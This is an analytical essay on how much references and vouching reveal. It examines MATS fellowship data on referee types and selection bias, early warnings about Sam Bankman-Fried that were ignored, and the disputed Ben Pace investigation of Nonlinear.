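MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* uses only the previous cohort, because the summer fellows had barely started when MATS did the analysis. It covers 86 fellows, whom mentors had scored on a scale of roughly 1 to 10. The 32 with a referee at an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65, and the other 54 averaged 7.31.

Again there is no margin of error, but a rough one can be estimated because MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* puts 25% to 35% of fellows in each cohort at 8 or above. If the scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1.1 points. The 95% interval for the gap then runs from slightly below zero to about 0.8 points, so the data are consistent with either a useful advantage or none.

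Gaps were just as large for other types of referee. The 40 fellows with a referee in university AI research scored 0.49 *lower* than the rest, and the nine with referees from other sciences scored 0.52 higher. If the result for AI safety referees proved their good judgment, we would also have to conclude, on somewhat better evidence, that AI professors are bad judges. It is more likely that some of these gaps are noise, since there were seven comparisons in such a small group.

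MATS also checked whether having an AI safety referee helped predict mentors' evaluations of fellows beyond the scores its central reviewers gave at admission. Among 59 fellows with complete data, the reviewers' scores alone accounted for 18.3% of the variation in mentors' evaluations, and adding whether a fellow had such a referee left the figure at 18.3%. One of the scores was for motivation to work on AI safety, so the reviewers may already have noticed whatever such a referee indicates.

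Mentors' evaluations are an imperfect measure of research ability. Two of the four qualities they score are knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, which gives people already in the field an advantage. MATS also found that a single overall impression explains 60% to 70% of the variation across the four scores. The mentor forming that impression usually chose the fellow and may already have read the references.

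### Why being ranked doesn't prove merit

Mentors could read the references of the applicants they ranked. If mentors believe that a colleague at Redwood judges candidates better than an insurance manager does, they will rank more of the colleague's candidates, so referee type will predict ranking even if the belief is wrong.

The labeller also recorded only where referees worked, so this analysis counts a lukewarm reference from an AI safety organisation the same as an enthusiastic one. The results concern having a certain kind of acquaintance and provide little evidence about whether that acquaintance's praise is accurate.

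An applicant with a referee at an AI safety organisation has usually worked or studied with someone there, and so has already passed a selection process and had some relevant training. They may therefore be a better researcher than other applicants, whatever the referee wrote. Fellowships also supply these connections. When MATS surveyed its alumni, the 123 who chose to reply mostly credited the programme with connections and a stronger CV, ahead of new skills.

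Sometimes the mentor knows the applicant directly. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looks at trainees of Neel Nanda, the Manifund regrantor at Google DeepMind. Eight of the fourteen who failed Stage 2 were still ranked, probably through Nanda's own selection process, which runs alongside the main one. Nanda had seen them work, whereas the language models had graded only their application materials. The rankings don't show whether he spotted ability that the score missed or favoured people he had trained.

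MATS nevertheless recommends drawing Stage 3 reviewers' attention to whether an applicant has an AI safety referee, because this was the strongest signal of any referee type, but adds that reviewers shouldn't give it too much weight as a predictor of performance. If reviewers act on the label at all, next year's data will show a stronger link between such referees and ranking, which will look like evidence that the label is useful. This would disadvantage the 89% of applicants who had no such referee. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) is a first-person account by someone admitted in the following round, who joined a stream run by OpenAI's safety team with no AI safety experience on their CV.

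### The applicants nobody evaluates

Mentors evaluate only the people MATS admits. Any study that judges a selection method by the later performance of the people it selected has this limitation, which can hide a real advantage.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a fellowship. One in five does well on a test and one in ten has a good reference, and test results and references are unrelated. A person with neither would score 5 for their performance as a fellow. A good test result goes with 2 extra points, and a good reference with another 2. The fellowship admits everyone who has a good test result, a good reference or both.

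| Applicant has | Number | Score as a fellow | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good test and good reference | 20 | 9 | yes |
| Good reference only | 80 | 7 | yes |
| Good test only | 180 | 7 | yes |
| Neither | 720 | 5 | no |

Among all 1,000 applicants, people with a good reference would average 7.4 and the others 5.4. Among those admitted, the averages are 7.4 and 7.0. Everyone admitted without a good reference had a good test result, so comparing only admitted people hides most of the advantage.

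The remaining gap of 0.4 is close to the 0.33 that MATS found. The true gap at MATS isn't necessarily 2 points, though, because the distortion depends on how heavily mentors relied on references, which nobody measured. If references in the example were worthless and the fellowship used them anyway, admitted fellows who had one would score 1.6 points below the others. A small positive gap could therefore be good evidence that references are useful if mentors relied on them heavily, but it would be very little evidence if mentors ignored them.

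The same problem affects MATS's best-known finding about its tests. In three cohorts, scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later evaluated them. MATS calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. But a useful test could produce the same pattern if applicants with poor scores got in only when they were strong in other ways.

This is less of a problem for a programme that turns few people away. A reader raised the same objection in a discussion of *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, which is about a student fellowship in effective altruism. The organisers agreed that it applied to two rounds in which they interviewed 37 and 40 people and admitted about 15. They thought their spring rounds, in which they admitted most applicants, were a fairer test of the scores.

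### A better test

MATS can't admit most of its 2,200 applicants, but it could use the last few places to test whether references help it choose fellows. Mentors would rank applicants without seeing any references, then read the references and rank them again. The changes would show how much references influence mentors. Where the two rankings disagreed about who should get a place, a coin toss would decide. Judges who hadn't seen the references or chosen the fellows would then assess the fellows' research. If the people mentors preferred after reading references did better work than those they had preferred before, the references would have helped to identify merit.

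If the two rankings disagreed about 20 places in each cohort, and the judges' scores varied as much as mentors' evaluations do, an advantage of a full point would probably show up within two cohorts. An advantage of a third of a point, as in the existing data, would take about 17 cohorts.

MATS already has some of what it would need to check referees' predictions. After the 12 weeks, fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS (2026) told applicants that these decisions depend on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work. The choice of measure would matter, though. In the previous cohort, reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans had almost no correlation with mentors' evaluations (0.06 among 86 fellows, according to MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*), so a referee who predicts one well may not predict the other.

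An easier step would be to study what referees wrote. MATS asks them all the same questions, so it could check whether applicants who received strong praise went on to do better research than those who received faint praise from the same kind of referee. It could also follow the later papers of applicants it rejected, which would include some of the people missing from mentors' evaluations. Over several cohorts, MATS could learn which of the referees who recommend many applicants praise everyone.

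## The vouching for Sam Bankman-Fried

If a referee overrates a researcher, the researcher's later papers may expose the mistake. Praise for someone's honesty is harder to check, because a dishonest person tries to look honest. Effective altruism's costliest error of this kind was vouching for Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX and funded the grants made by the Future Fund and its regrantors. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, more than $8 billion of customers' money was gone. A New York court later convicted him of fraud and sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

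### Early trust

Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), met Bankman-Fried, then an MIT student, in 2013. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, MacAskill persuaded him to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate the money. Bankman-Fried became a trader on Wall Street, joined the board of CEA's American arm, and worked for CEA for two months in late 2017.

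That autumn he started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run CEA. Semafor, a news site in which Bankman-Fried was an investor, reported that two donors from the movement made the firm's large early loans. Luke Ding lent $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lent $110 million in the cryptocurrency ether. TIME's sources thought that raising so much elsewhere would have taken months and come with worse terms. But the loans carried 43% interest, so the lenders evidently knew they were taking a risk.

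Bankman-Fried's first employees were also effective altruists. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's account of Michael Lewis's book about him, he wanted staff he could trust because cryptocurrency is easy to steal. Shared values replaced some of the controls a trading firm would normally have.

### The 2018 walkout

Alameda was soon in trouble. A post-mortem by Bankman-Fried, described by Semafor, showed that in February 2018 the firm lost nearly all of the $15 million it had made in its first four months. About $4 million in cryptocurrency also went missing, and according to Prospect's retelling of Lewis's account, Bankman-Fried and his managers fell out over what to do about it. One of the people who resigned disputes that this was the main issue, and reported in a comment on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) that they had checked the agenda for the final meeting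 and found nothing about hiding the loss from investors.

At that meeting, in early April, four executives offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he would step down. He refused the next day. All four resigned, along with about half of the 30 employees. In a planning document that TIME reviewed, the executives accused him of "gross negligence", of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor results. They wrote that he "will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain".

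Leaving Alameda meant making sacrifices. Mac Aulay, an Australian, soon had to leave the United States because her visa depended on the job. Ben West had given up a company he founded to join Alameda, and quit after about three months. Quitting over a founder's conduct is better evidence than complaining about it, much as a vouch means more when the referee has something to lose.

They didn't all think equally badly of him, though. West (2023), in *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*, remembers him as a terrible manager who played video games during conversations. But Bankman-Fried let West advise applicants not to join, and paid him cash for shares that most start-ups would not have given him.

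### Who knew what

The evidence about what happened next varies a lot in quality.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Executives accused Bankman-Fried of lying | Their planning document, which TIME reviewed |
| MacAskill dismissed one person's worries as "rumor" | That person's email to other leaders, which TIME reviewed |
| Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky | Four unnamed people who spoke to TIME |
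| MacAskill took Bankman-Fried's side | Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, who spoke to Mac Aulay just after a call with MacAskill |
| CEA's trustees considered the allegations in 2018 and did nothing | One unnamed person who spoke to Semafor |
| CEA investigated in 2019, with MacAskill's help | One unnamed person who spoke to TIME |
| MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried in 2022 | Text messages released in a lawsuit |

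Beckstead later ran the Future Fund, and Karnofsky was a leader of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

TIME found no one who alleged a crime by the movement's leaders. None of the people who warned them said they had reported specific crimes or foreseen the fraud, and prosecutors date its start to 2019, a year after the walkout. Kerry Vaughan, who publicly criticized how the movement treated the early warnings, said in a comment on the resignation letter from Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues that he was not claiming the leaders or the Future Fund's staff knew of any fraud. Still, one reader of MacAskill's reflections pointed out that the executives had accused Bankman-Fried of misleading investors, which is close to an accusation of fraud.

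MacAskill's account is milder than that of TIME's sources. He says he heard about the dispute only afterwards, from people who called Bankman-Fried reckless, uninterested in management and bad at handling conflict. TIME's sources say they also told him that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. Several people who had left Alameda or cut their investment in it read a draft of MacAskill's account and told him it was accurate. The difference matters because dishonesty is a stronger reason than poor management not to vouch for someone.

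Bouscal also told TIME that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay. MacAskill replied on a podcast that he had since contacted the person concerned, who agreed the conversation was heated but didn't think he had meant to intimidate her. He remembered the argument being about something else, which one reader found hard to believe.

MacAskill asked an investor close to the dispute whether to remove Bankman-Fried from CEA's board, and the investor saw no need. A CEA employee later suggested that Bankman-Fried step down, partly because CEA now employed people from Alameda who were unhappy with him. He left in mid-2019, when CEA began to reform the board. CEA gave no public explanation, which avoided a fight but meant that people who met him later learned nothing from his departure.

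### How the warnings lost force

According to two of TIME's sources, leaders dismissed the dispute as "he said-she said". MacAskill writes that both sides made claims and he had no view about who was more in the right. That would be reasonable if two founders had fallen out, but here the whole management team had left. Their stories were correlated, since they had worked in the same office and some were close friends, but they had seen different things first-hand, including the accounts, the trades and the meetings with investors.

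Part of the difficulty was that nobody had one decisive story. According to DL News, Mac Aulay left because of what she called "100 small things" that Bankman-Fried had done. These are harder to remember and repeat than a single theft. People soon shorten them to "she thinks he's untrustworthy", and the listener must decide how much to trust her.

Some leaders didn't trust her much. A senior member of the movement told TIME that they held her part in CEA's internal politics against her. Bankman-Fried had been MacAskill's friend for several years and was also a donor. None of this had any bearing on whether Alameda misreported its numbers, which someone could have checked.

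People who wanted jobs in the movement had reason to keep quiet. One early employee, who had stayed silent, told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement and closeness to MacAskill discouraged criticism. Another source said that Bankman-Fried had threatened to destroy the source and boasted that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him instead. West, however, experienced no retaliation, and his severance agreement had no non-disparagement clause.

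Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, writing as So8res (2023), recalls in *A personal reflection on SBF* that he heard in 2018 that several friends had been burned at Alameda. He didn't pry, partly because he believed one of them had signed a non-disparagement agreement. According to West, nobody who left seems to have signed one.

One reader of MacAskill's reflections had estimated in November 2021 that FTX's customers faced a 10% yearly risk of losing their money, and had also heard that FTX was spending recklessly. The reader told someone, who later remembered almost none of it. The reader suspects that little of this reached MacAskill because people saw him as a supporter of Bankman-Fried. People who publicly vouch for someone are therefore likely to hear bad news about that person later than others do.

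Then Bankman-Fried became a billionaire. Many of those who left in 2018 had predicted that Alameda would fail. When it and FTX grew enormously, they concluded that they had misjudged him. One wrote in 2023 that they had "conceded epistemic defeat". MacAskill drew the same conclusion, or thought that Bankman-Fried had matured.

But the critics had made a business forecast and a judgment of character, and only the forecast was wrong. Suppose one founder in ten is seriously dishonest, and managers walk out and accuse the founder of lying at 30% of firms with dishonest founders and at 5% of the others. After a walkout, the chance that the founder is dishonest is

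(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.03 / 0.075 = 40%.

If the firm then makes a fortune, the chance that its founder is dishonest stays at 40% unless honest founders are more likely than dishonest ones to get rich. They would have to be six times as likely to bring the chance back down to 10%, which is hard to believe of a lightly regulated industry. A 40% chance is a very good reason to see audited accounts before agreeing to run the founder's foundation, though it isn't a reason to denounce him.

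MacAskill was also reassured because, by 2022, former critics were advising the Future Fund, working as its regrantors, accepting its grants or trading on FTX. A reader objected that this proved nothing, because people had a financial reason to stay friendly with FTX. That is a fair objection for those who took grants, since they risked very little. Those who kept their own savings on FTX believed the money was safe, but some of them were relying on the same success that had impressed everyone else.

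Bankman-Fried's money also gave people a reason not to believe the warnings. The Future Fund gave away more than $160 million in under nine months, including about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill. A former colleague of MacAskill's told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich. His wealth doesn't explain very well how people responded in 2018, when MacAskill expected Alameda to fail, but it may explain why so few reconsidered the warnings in late 2021, when Beckstead was setting up the fund and MacAskill agreed to advise it.

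### The text to Elon Musk

In late March 2022 MacAskill texted Elon Musk, who was interested in buying Twitter, and offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried, whom he called "my collaborator". MacAskill thought Bankman-Fried could easily put in $3 billion, and perhaps as much as $15 billion with outside financing, according to messages reported by Fortune (2022). Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him. "Very much so!" MacAskill answered, adding that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to making the long-term future of humanity go well.

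Musk needed to know whether Bankman-Fried had the money and would keep to an agreement, but MacAskill's reply was about Bankman-Fried's goals. MacAskill had good evidence for those, or thought he did, because Bankman-Fried had donated for years and rarely took a day off. He had no comparable evidence about the money. Musk also could not have learned from the reply that half of Alameda's staff had once walked out, or how much charities close to MacAskill were receiving from the Future Fund.

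The vouch seems to have done Musk no harm. A Morgan Stanley banker also recommended Bankman-Fried in April, calling him an "ultra genius". Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter* (2022) reported that Musk and Bankman-Fried eventually spoke by phone, after which Bankman-Fried backed off. MacAskill said in 2024 that he had only wanted to introduce them and had no strong view on whether Twitter was a good investment. He was in touch with Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half of his immense fortune. That is a sensible reason for a warm introduction. When Musk asked for something stronger, MacAskill could have said that he knew Bankman-Fried's charitable work but not his accounts.

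Soares caught himself answering the wrong question in the same way. In late 2020 a friend who had been at Alameda asked him whether it would be good if Bankman-Fried became very successful. Soares considered whether Bankman-Fried secretly had selfish aims, decided that he probably didn't, and said yes. The friend had meant that Bankman-Fried did harm while pursuing good aims. Soares had encouraged the friend to go public and offered his support, but his answer undercut the offer. Later, when relatives asked whether Bankman-Fried was legitimate, Soares found himself answering that the charities were legitimate.

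### What professional investors missed

MacAskill's strongest defence is that people whose job was to check FTX also missed the fraud. Temasek, a Singaporean state investor, spent eight months checking FTX, read audited accounts that showed a profit, and then lost $275 million. According to a comment on West's post, part of the explanation is that nobody had asked the auditors to examine FTX's internal controls. An audit without that examination reveals little about who can move the customers' money.

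One investor, Alexander Pack, did walk away, though from Alameda and much earlier. He met its executives more than a dozen times in 2018 and 2019, when his firm Dragonfly was considering investing a couple of million dollars. Beltran (2022), in *In 2020 Sam Bankman-Fried tweeted about a VC ‘horror story.’*, reports that Pack found falling profits, no auditor, "chaotic spreadsheets" and trading errors that had cost about $15 million. Bankman-Fried refused to name his original lenders because he didn't want Pack to talk to them. He also planned to hide the new investment from those lenders, and Pack realised that Bankman-Fried could just as easily hide things from him.

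Pack found deception but no fraud. Bankman-Fried gives a different account of the talks. He says he rejected Dragonfly's offer as too low, and that the firm came back months later to ask for a share of another deal. Whoever ended the talks, Pack had learned a great deal by asking for records and for people to call. Pack thinks the experience also taught Bankman-Fried to hide warning signs better from later investors.

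Later investors had less reason to be careful. Venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail and a few to pay for the rest, so a modest chance of fraud may not put them off. Some also had a financial tie to the man they were assessing. Clark reported in *FTX’s Bankman-Fried Quietly Invested More than $500 Million in Sequoia* that Bankman-Fried had invested in the funds of some of his backers, including Sequoia. People in the movement, in turn, were reassured by Sequoia's investment. The reader who had forecast a 10% risk halved it by March 2022, partly because Sequoia had invested and FTX had passed an audit.

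Informal references did no better, since meeting Bankman-Fried could not reveal where customers' deposits were. In late 2021 a financier considering a major deal with FTX asked his friend Michael Lewis to assess Bankman-Fried. Lewis went for a hike with him and came away charmed and puzzled, according to Air Mail's *Going Infinite*.

Since FTX's investors missed the fraud, it is unreasonable to expect that a philosopher or a grantmaker would have uncovered it in 2022. The investors' failure is a weaker defence of vouching for Bankman-Fried. They were judging whether FTX would make them money, while MacAskill had said publicly that Bankman-Fried was a good man, and he had heard complaints that many of the investors probably hadn't.

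### Investigations and new checks

Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA, hired the law firm Mintz in December 2022 to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz's lawyers did dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. They found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the fraud. Halperin (2023), a lawyer at the firm, noted that this was consistent with testimony at the trial, where three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues said that only they and he had known.

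This finding covers only whether people knew of the crime. Effective Ventures published no conclusion about whether they had been careless about warnings. It kept the report private to protect witnesses and its own legal position. Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from its American board over how leaders had acted before and after the collapse, wanted an outside investigation with public results. Effective Ventures decided against one, expecting that it would cost a lot and reveal little new.

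The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, also found no wrongdoing. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed its conclusion that the trustees had "acted diligently and quickly" to protect the charity. Much of the praise was for their response after the collapse. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* reported, for example, that the trustees told Britain's National Crime Agency that their FTX donations might be proceeds of crime. The British and American charities together paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, as much as they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

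CEA had a policy for vetting donors before the Future Fund opened. It announced the policy in 2021, after prosecutors charged another cryptocurrency donor, Ben Delo. It hired an outside firm to research anyone who gave more than $20,000 a year, according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022). It is unclear how much effort went into those checks, or whether anyone put the 2018 allegations in Bankman-Fried's file.

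After the collapse, Effective Ventures began checking the background of everyone who gave or seemed likely to give more than $50,000. It kept a list of people whose money it would refuse, and gave more weight to doubts about a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime. At least one of its projects decided not to approach a donor as a result. Effective Ventures also made it safer for staff to report misconduct. It began requiring a character reference from board candidates, and questioned people who had worked with the candidates but weren't listed as references.

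These changes would probably not have caught the fraud at FTX. The database that Effective Ventures used for its checks mostly records legal cases and published reports of misconduct, so a search in early 2022 would have found nothing against Bankman-Fried. Effective Ventures' American chief executive thought that finding the fraud would have required at least an expert financial audit. But a file recording the walkout might have made people slower to vouch for Bankman-Fried.

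Effective Ventures has also been closing down and turning its projects into separate charities. One bad donor can no longer endanger all of them at once. But each charity now keeps its own records, so a warning given to one may never reach the others.

### Honesty, and why research is different

MacAskill now blames a "halo effect", in which people who admire one quality in someone assume that person has other good qualities. He had publicly praised Bankman-Fried for being vegan and driving a Toyota Corolla, which he took as honest signs that Bankman-Fried meant to give his fortune away. When he saw the luxurious apartments where FTX's staff lived, he asked one of them, Nishad Singh, about the housing. Singh said that FTX needed somewhere attractive and secure to house employees. Everyone MacAskill knew had thought Singh was kind and honest, but Singh later pleaded guilty to his part in the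 fraud.

Even a true account of a donor's generosity reveals little about how he treats other people's money. MacAskill thinks it would have helped much more to know that FTX had no working board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. An adviser can ask about those without accusing anyone, and the answers are much easier to check than a friend's opinion. West similarly wants checks that happen by default, so that nobody has to decide whether the warning signs are bad enough to justify them. A friend also has no reason to feel insulted by a request for proof if every large donor has to show who controls the company's money.

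The case is much weaker evidence about whether trusted people can pick good researchers. Bankman-Fried was a donor, and his fraud is no evidence of whether the Future Fund chose its grantees well. A referee who praises a scientist's choice of questions can point to papers, code and failed experiments, and other experts can read the same work and disagree. FTX's outside admirers couldn't see the evidence that mattered. The most similar risk in research is faked data, since a supervisor who has never looked at the raw results knows as little about whether they are genuine as MacAskill knew about FTX's accounts.

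## Conflicting references about Nonlinear

Four months after FTX collapsed, Ben Pace had to weigh a much vaguer warning about Nonlinear, which starts and funds small AI safety projects. Pace worked for Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation Habryka leads, and decided who could use its shared office in Berkeley, where many visitors worked on AI safety. In early 2023 Kat Woods and Drew Spartz of Nonlinear asked to visit for a week. Woods had founded Nonlinear in 2021 with Drew's brother, Emerson Spartz, who paid for most of it himself.

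Pace usually read some of an applicant's writing and contacted a few of their references he already trusted. The references Woods had listed were positive or strongly positive. Then someone she hadn't listed urged him to refuse the visit. This person knew former employees who felt Nonlinear had taken advantage of them, particularly over pay. The employees feared retaliation and didn't want to come forward.

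### Why he admitted them

Pace took the warning seriously, but it contained few details he could check. He reasoned that if he barred people on reports like this, anyone could keep out someone they disliked. He also thought some of Nonlinear's projects were good, and he wanted to form his own opinion of Woods during a short visit. He accepted the application and told her that the warning troubled him.

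He is right to worry about abuse, because a complaint becomes weaker evidence once people know that one is enough to bar an applicant. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 applicants have seriously mistreated their staff, and 30% of those 50 attract an anonymous complaint. If 2% of the other 950 also attract one, through malice or misunderstanding, the office receives 15 true complaints and 19 false ones, so 44% are true. If automatically barring people who attract complaints triples the number of false ones, the share falls to 21%. More real victims might also speak up, but even if that doubled the number of true complaints, the share would reach only 34%.

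Each of these figures is far above the 5% the office started from, so a complaint is still a good reason to ask more questions. How much doubt to accept depends on the decision. A host can end a bad week in an office early, but someone who moves abroad to live and work with an employer has much more to lose.

### Where the warnings came from

During the visit, another person at the office told Pace that they knew two people who had suffered badly at Nonlinear. These were the former employees whom Pace later called Alice and Chloe. The first critic was a friend of Chloe's, so the two warnings were correlated.

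The story had also changed in the retelling. The second critic said that Nonlinear had failed to pay what it promised. After investigating, Pace thought that the pay was very low and that the employees had expected more, but that Nonlinear mostly hadn't broken a promise about salary.

An anonymous commenter had raised similar concerns in November 2022 under *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*, which offered help to organisations that had lost FTX money. The commenter had heard from various people that Nonlinear mistreated employees, but warned that a community which relies too much on gossip will have problems, and thought readers could still reasonably apply. Nonlinear says the forum later banned someone for using multiple accounts in that discussion, which had made the criticism look more widely shared than it was.

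By Pace's account, when he raised the concerns with Woods over lunch, she repeatedly told him not to trust Alice and said she advised others not to hire or fund Alice. She described Chloe as fine but unsuited to the job. Woods and Alice each knew a lot about the other's conduct and had a strong reason to discredit the other.

### The investigation

Pace had first wanted to post one paragraph in the office's chat channel. According to his *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation*, he wrote in the draft that he had heard anonymous reports, could not vouch for them, thought something seriously bad had probably happened, and was still inviting Nonlinear. The second critic asked him not to post it because it might provoke reprisals against Alice and Chloe. The critic also asked him not to speak to Woods. He refused that request because he was considering withdrawing her invitation and thought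 she should have a chance to answer.

The short warning became an investigation that Pace first estimated at 100 to 200 hours and later at about 320. He spent more than 30 hours on calls with 10 to 15 people who had dealt professionally with Nonlinear's leaders. In September 2023 he published a long account of what Alice and Chloe had told him. It described low pay, isolation, heavy dependence on the founders, and intimidation that kept both women quiet. People he trusted vouched for Chloe's word. He also reported that some others questioned Alice's, though she had readily shown him messages and bank records when he asked.

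Pace told readers that he had searched for negative information, and asked them to consider how bad they would expect the results to be. This is the right question, but few readers can answer it, because they don't know what six months of looking for complaints would reveal about an ordinary small employer. Woods's list had the opposite bias, because it selected for praise.

After publication, he also gave Alice and Chloe $5,000 each of his own money to compensate them for their time and courage. Nonlinear objected that he had promised the money before seeing its evidence, which made it harder for him to conclude that Alice and Chloe were wrong. Many American newspapers refuse to pay sources because payment can distort the source's account and the reporter's judgment.

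### Nonlinear's reply

Nonlinear responded in December 2023 with *Nonlinear's Evidence*, written mainly by Woods, and an appendix of about 200 pages. It says that Pace's central claims are false or misleading, or make ordinary difficulties sound catastrophic. Nonlinear provided a work contract, messages, payment records and transcripts of job interviews. It also says that Alice had accused 28 people of abuse, including most of her previous employers, and that several of Pace's sources had warned him she was unreliable.

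If Alice had made many false accusations, that would be a good reason to doubt an accusation that rested on her word alone. But Nonlinear removed the names and details from its list of her earlier accusations, so readers could not find out which were true. It did this partly to protect the people involved. Pace also had reasons for hiding his sources, so readers had to weigh anonymous evidence from both sides.

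Ozy Brennan, a blogger who read the whole reply and did some independent checking, counted at least three factual errors by Pace and thought several of his other statements were misleading. Brennan also said that Woods systematically misrepresented Pace and Chloe, often by putting quotation marks around her own paraphrases. Records could largely settle some of the disputed points.

| Subject | Pace's account | Nonlinear's reply | What Brennan found |
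|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe's pay | a verbal agreement worth about $75,000 a year, but only $1,000 a month in cash | a written contract for $1,000 a month plus living costs, a package worth about $70,000 | both women had agreed to the system, but expenses are worth less to an employee than cash |
| Timing of Alice's pay | she had to wait for money | Nonlinear paid consistently on time | two payments reached her late, though Nonlinear had sent one of them on time |
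| Housing | employees could not live apart from the founders | Alice lived or worked elsewhere for two of her four months | she did spend long periods away, but Nonlinear did not dispute refusing to pay for separate housing |
| Size of staff | about seven, besides the core team | 21 | at least 12 to 14, depending on who counts as an employee |

Brennan concluded that the two sides agreed on the general outline of what happened and disagreed mainly about whether it was bad. Contracts and bank records can't settle that disagreement, and they help even less in deciding whether Alice and Chloe were right to be afraid.

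Nonlinear stressed that only two of its 21 workers had complained. It said that everyone who had joined since those two left gave a positive review overall, and that Pace had spoken to none of these people. He should have, since they could have told him whether the problems were a pattern. But only Alice and Chloe had lived with the founders while working for them, and Nonlinear stopped that arrangement afterwards. A remote worker can honestly praise an employer without knowing how it treated workers who lived with the founders. One of Woods's former workers similarly advised Pace to be wary of references from anyone who had never worked under her.

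### Publishing before seeing the evidence

Nonlinear received a list of the claims about three days before publication and the full draft less than a day before. Its leaders spoke to Pace for three hours, told him many of the claims were false and asked for a week to assemble proof. Pace and Habryka refused, and Nonlinear threatened to sue. Spencer Greenberg, who knew both sides' arguments by then, read the draft and pointed out errors, some of which Pace corrected. Two hours before publication, Greenberg sent messages that contradicted another claim, but Lightcone decided it was too late to change the text.

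Pace's sources feared retaliation and expected him to publish on the agreed date. Habryka thought that the threat to sue was meant to intimidate, and that his staff had already spent enough time on the investigation. One outside critic replied that most of the disputed events had only five witnesses, and that Lightcone had spent hundreds of hours on the case before putting the full list of claims to three of those witnesses. Interviews with other people could show what Nonlinear's leaders were generally like, but not what had happened when only those five were present.

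The critic and Habryka agreed on a simplified version of the case, which the critic put to three journalists, two of whom employed the critic. One would have delayed publication. Another said the decision depended on how good the group's evidence was, and would have pressed for specifics. The third warned against promising sources a publication date, because an investigation isn't finished until the facts are ready.

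This is the strongest criticism of Pace's process. After six months, one more week would have added little risk for Alice and Chloe, since Nonlinear already knew the article was coming. A week might not have been enough for a full reply, which took Nonlinear three months to publish. But Nonlinear could have sent the contract and the most important messages quickly, and Pace could have left out any claim he had no time to recheck.

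Pace later conceded in the discussion of *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* that his process was biased against Nonlinear, and that this would normally be unfair. He defended it because he thought the threat of retaliation was credible, and said that if the fear was essentially groundless he had made "a fairly serious mistake". A reader objected that he had tied himself to an outcome by waiting until he had a case strong enough to protect the accusers. Pace replied that if he had found the accusations false, he would probably have published a short note saying so. This reply does not cover the case in which he could not tell whether they were true, which another reader thought was what Alice and Chloe feared most. A weak public accusation could have exposed them to Nonlinear's anger without persuading anyone else.

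To show how easily anyone could use Pace's method, Woods included in her reply a short, alarming account of Pace himself, based on anonymous complaints. She then told readers that the account was unfair and that they shouldn't change their opinion of him much. She made her point, but she also published anonymous accusations against him.

### When a bad reference is retaliation

Among other things, Alice and Chloe feared a kind of informal reference. They told Pace that Nonlinear might contact their employers, recommend firing them and pass on damaging stories in confidence.

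Woods says that Alice had spent months damaging Nonlinear with false stories, and that event organisers had stopped inviting its staff. She asked Alice to stop, and warned her that if Woods had to defend herself by telling the truth, it would end Alice's career. Woods thinks a private warning was kinder than going straight to the public. She also complains that people call a junior person brave for describing a conflict but accuse a senior person of retaliation for doing the same. Brennan thought about the issue at length and ended up confused about what "retaliation" means.

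If Woods knew something about Alice that a future employer needed to hear, the employer needed it whether or not Alice criticised Nonlinear. According to Pace, Woods hoped that she and her former employees would say nothing bad about each other. That bargain would leave employers considering Alice, and job seekers considering Nonlinear, with too little information. Woods was still entitled to answer people who had heard the accusations, which is easier to defend than contacting an employer who hasn't asked.

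### Grants and warnings that did not meet

Nonlinear received most of its large grants before any of this was public. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) lists a recommendation of $599,000 from the first half of 2022, the third largest in a round with five Recommenders. None of the Recommenders publicly disowned it, though at least one disowned another grant in the same round. The Future Fund also gave Nonlinear $250,000.

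Alice and Chloe were still with Nonlinear for most or all of that half-year, so even a careful reference check might have found little. Current staff depend on the founders and may not speak freely, and neither woman had yet left and discussed her experience with people elsewhere. The grant is therefore equally weak evidence that SFF's Recommenders were careless and that Nonlinear treated its staff well, although a later funder might easily have taken the $599,000 as an endorsement of the whole organisation.

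By mid-2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism's Community Health team, which handles complaints about people's conduct, had heard many of the concerns. The complainants asked the centre not to tell Nonlinear, which protected them but left Nonlinear unable to respond when invitations stopped. A reader later asked two members of the team, who also advised the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, whether they had warned the fund before it gave Nonlinear $73,000 at the end of 2022. Advisers in their position have to either break a complainant's confidence or let a grantmaker decide without the information.

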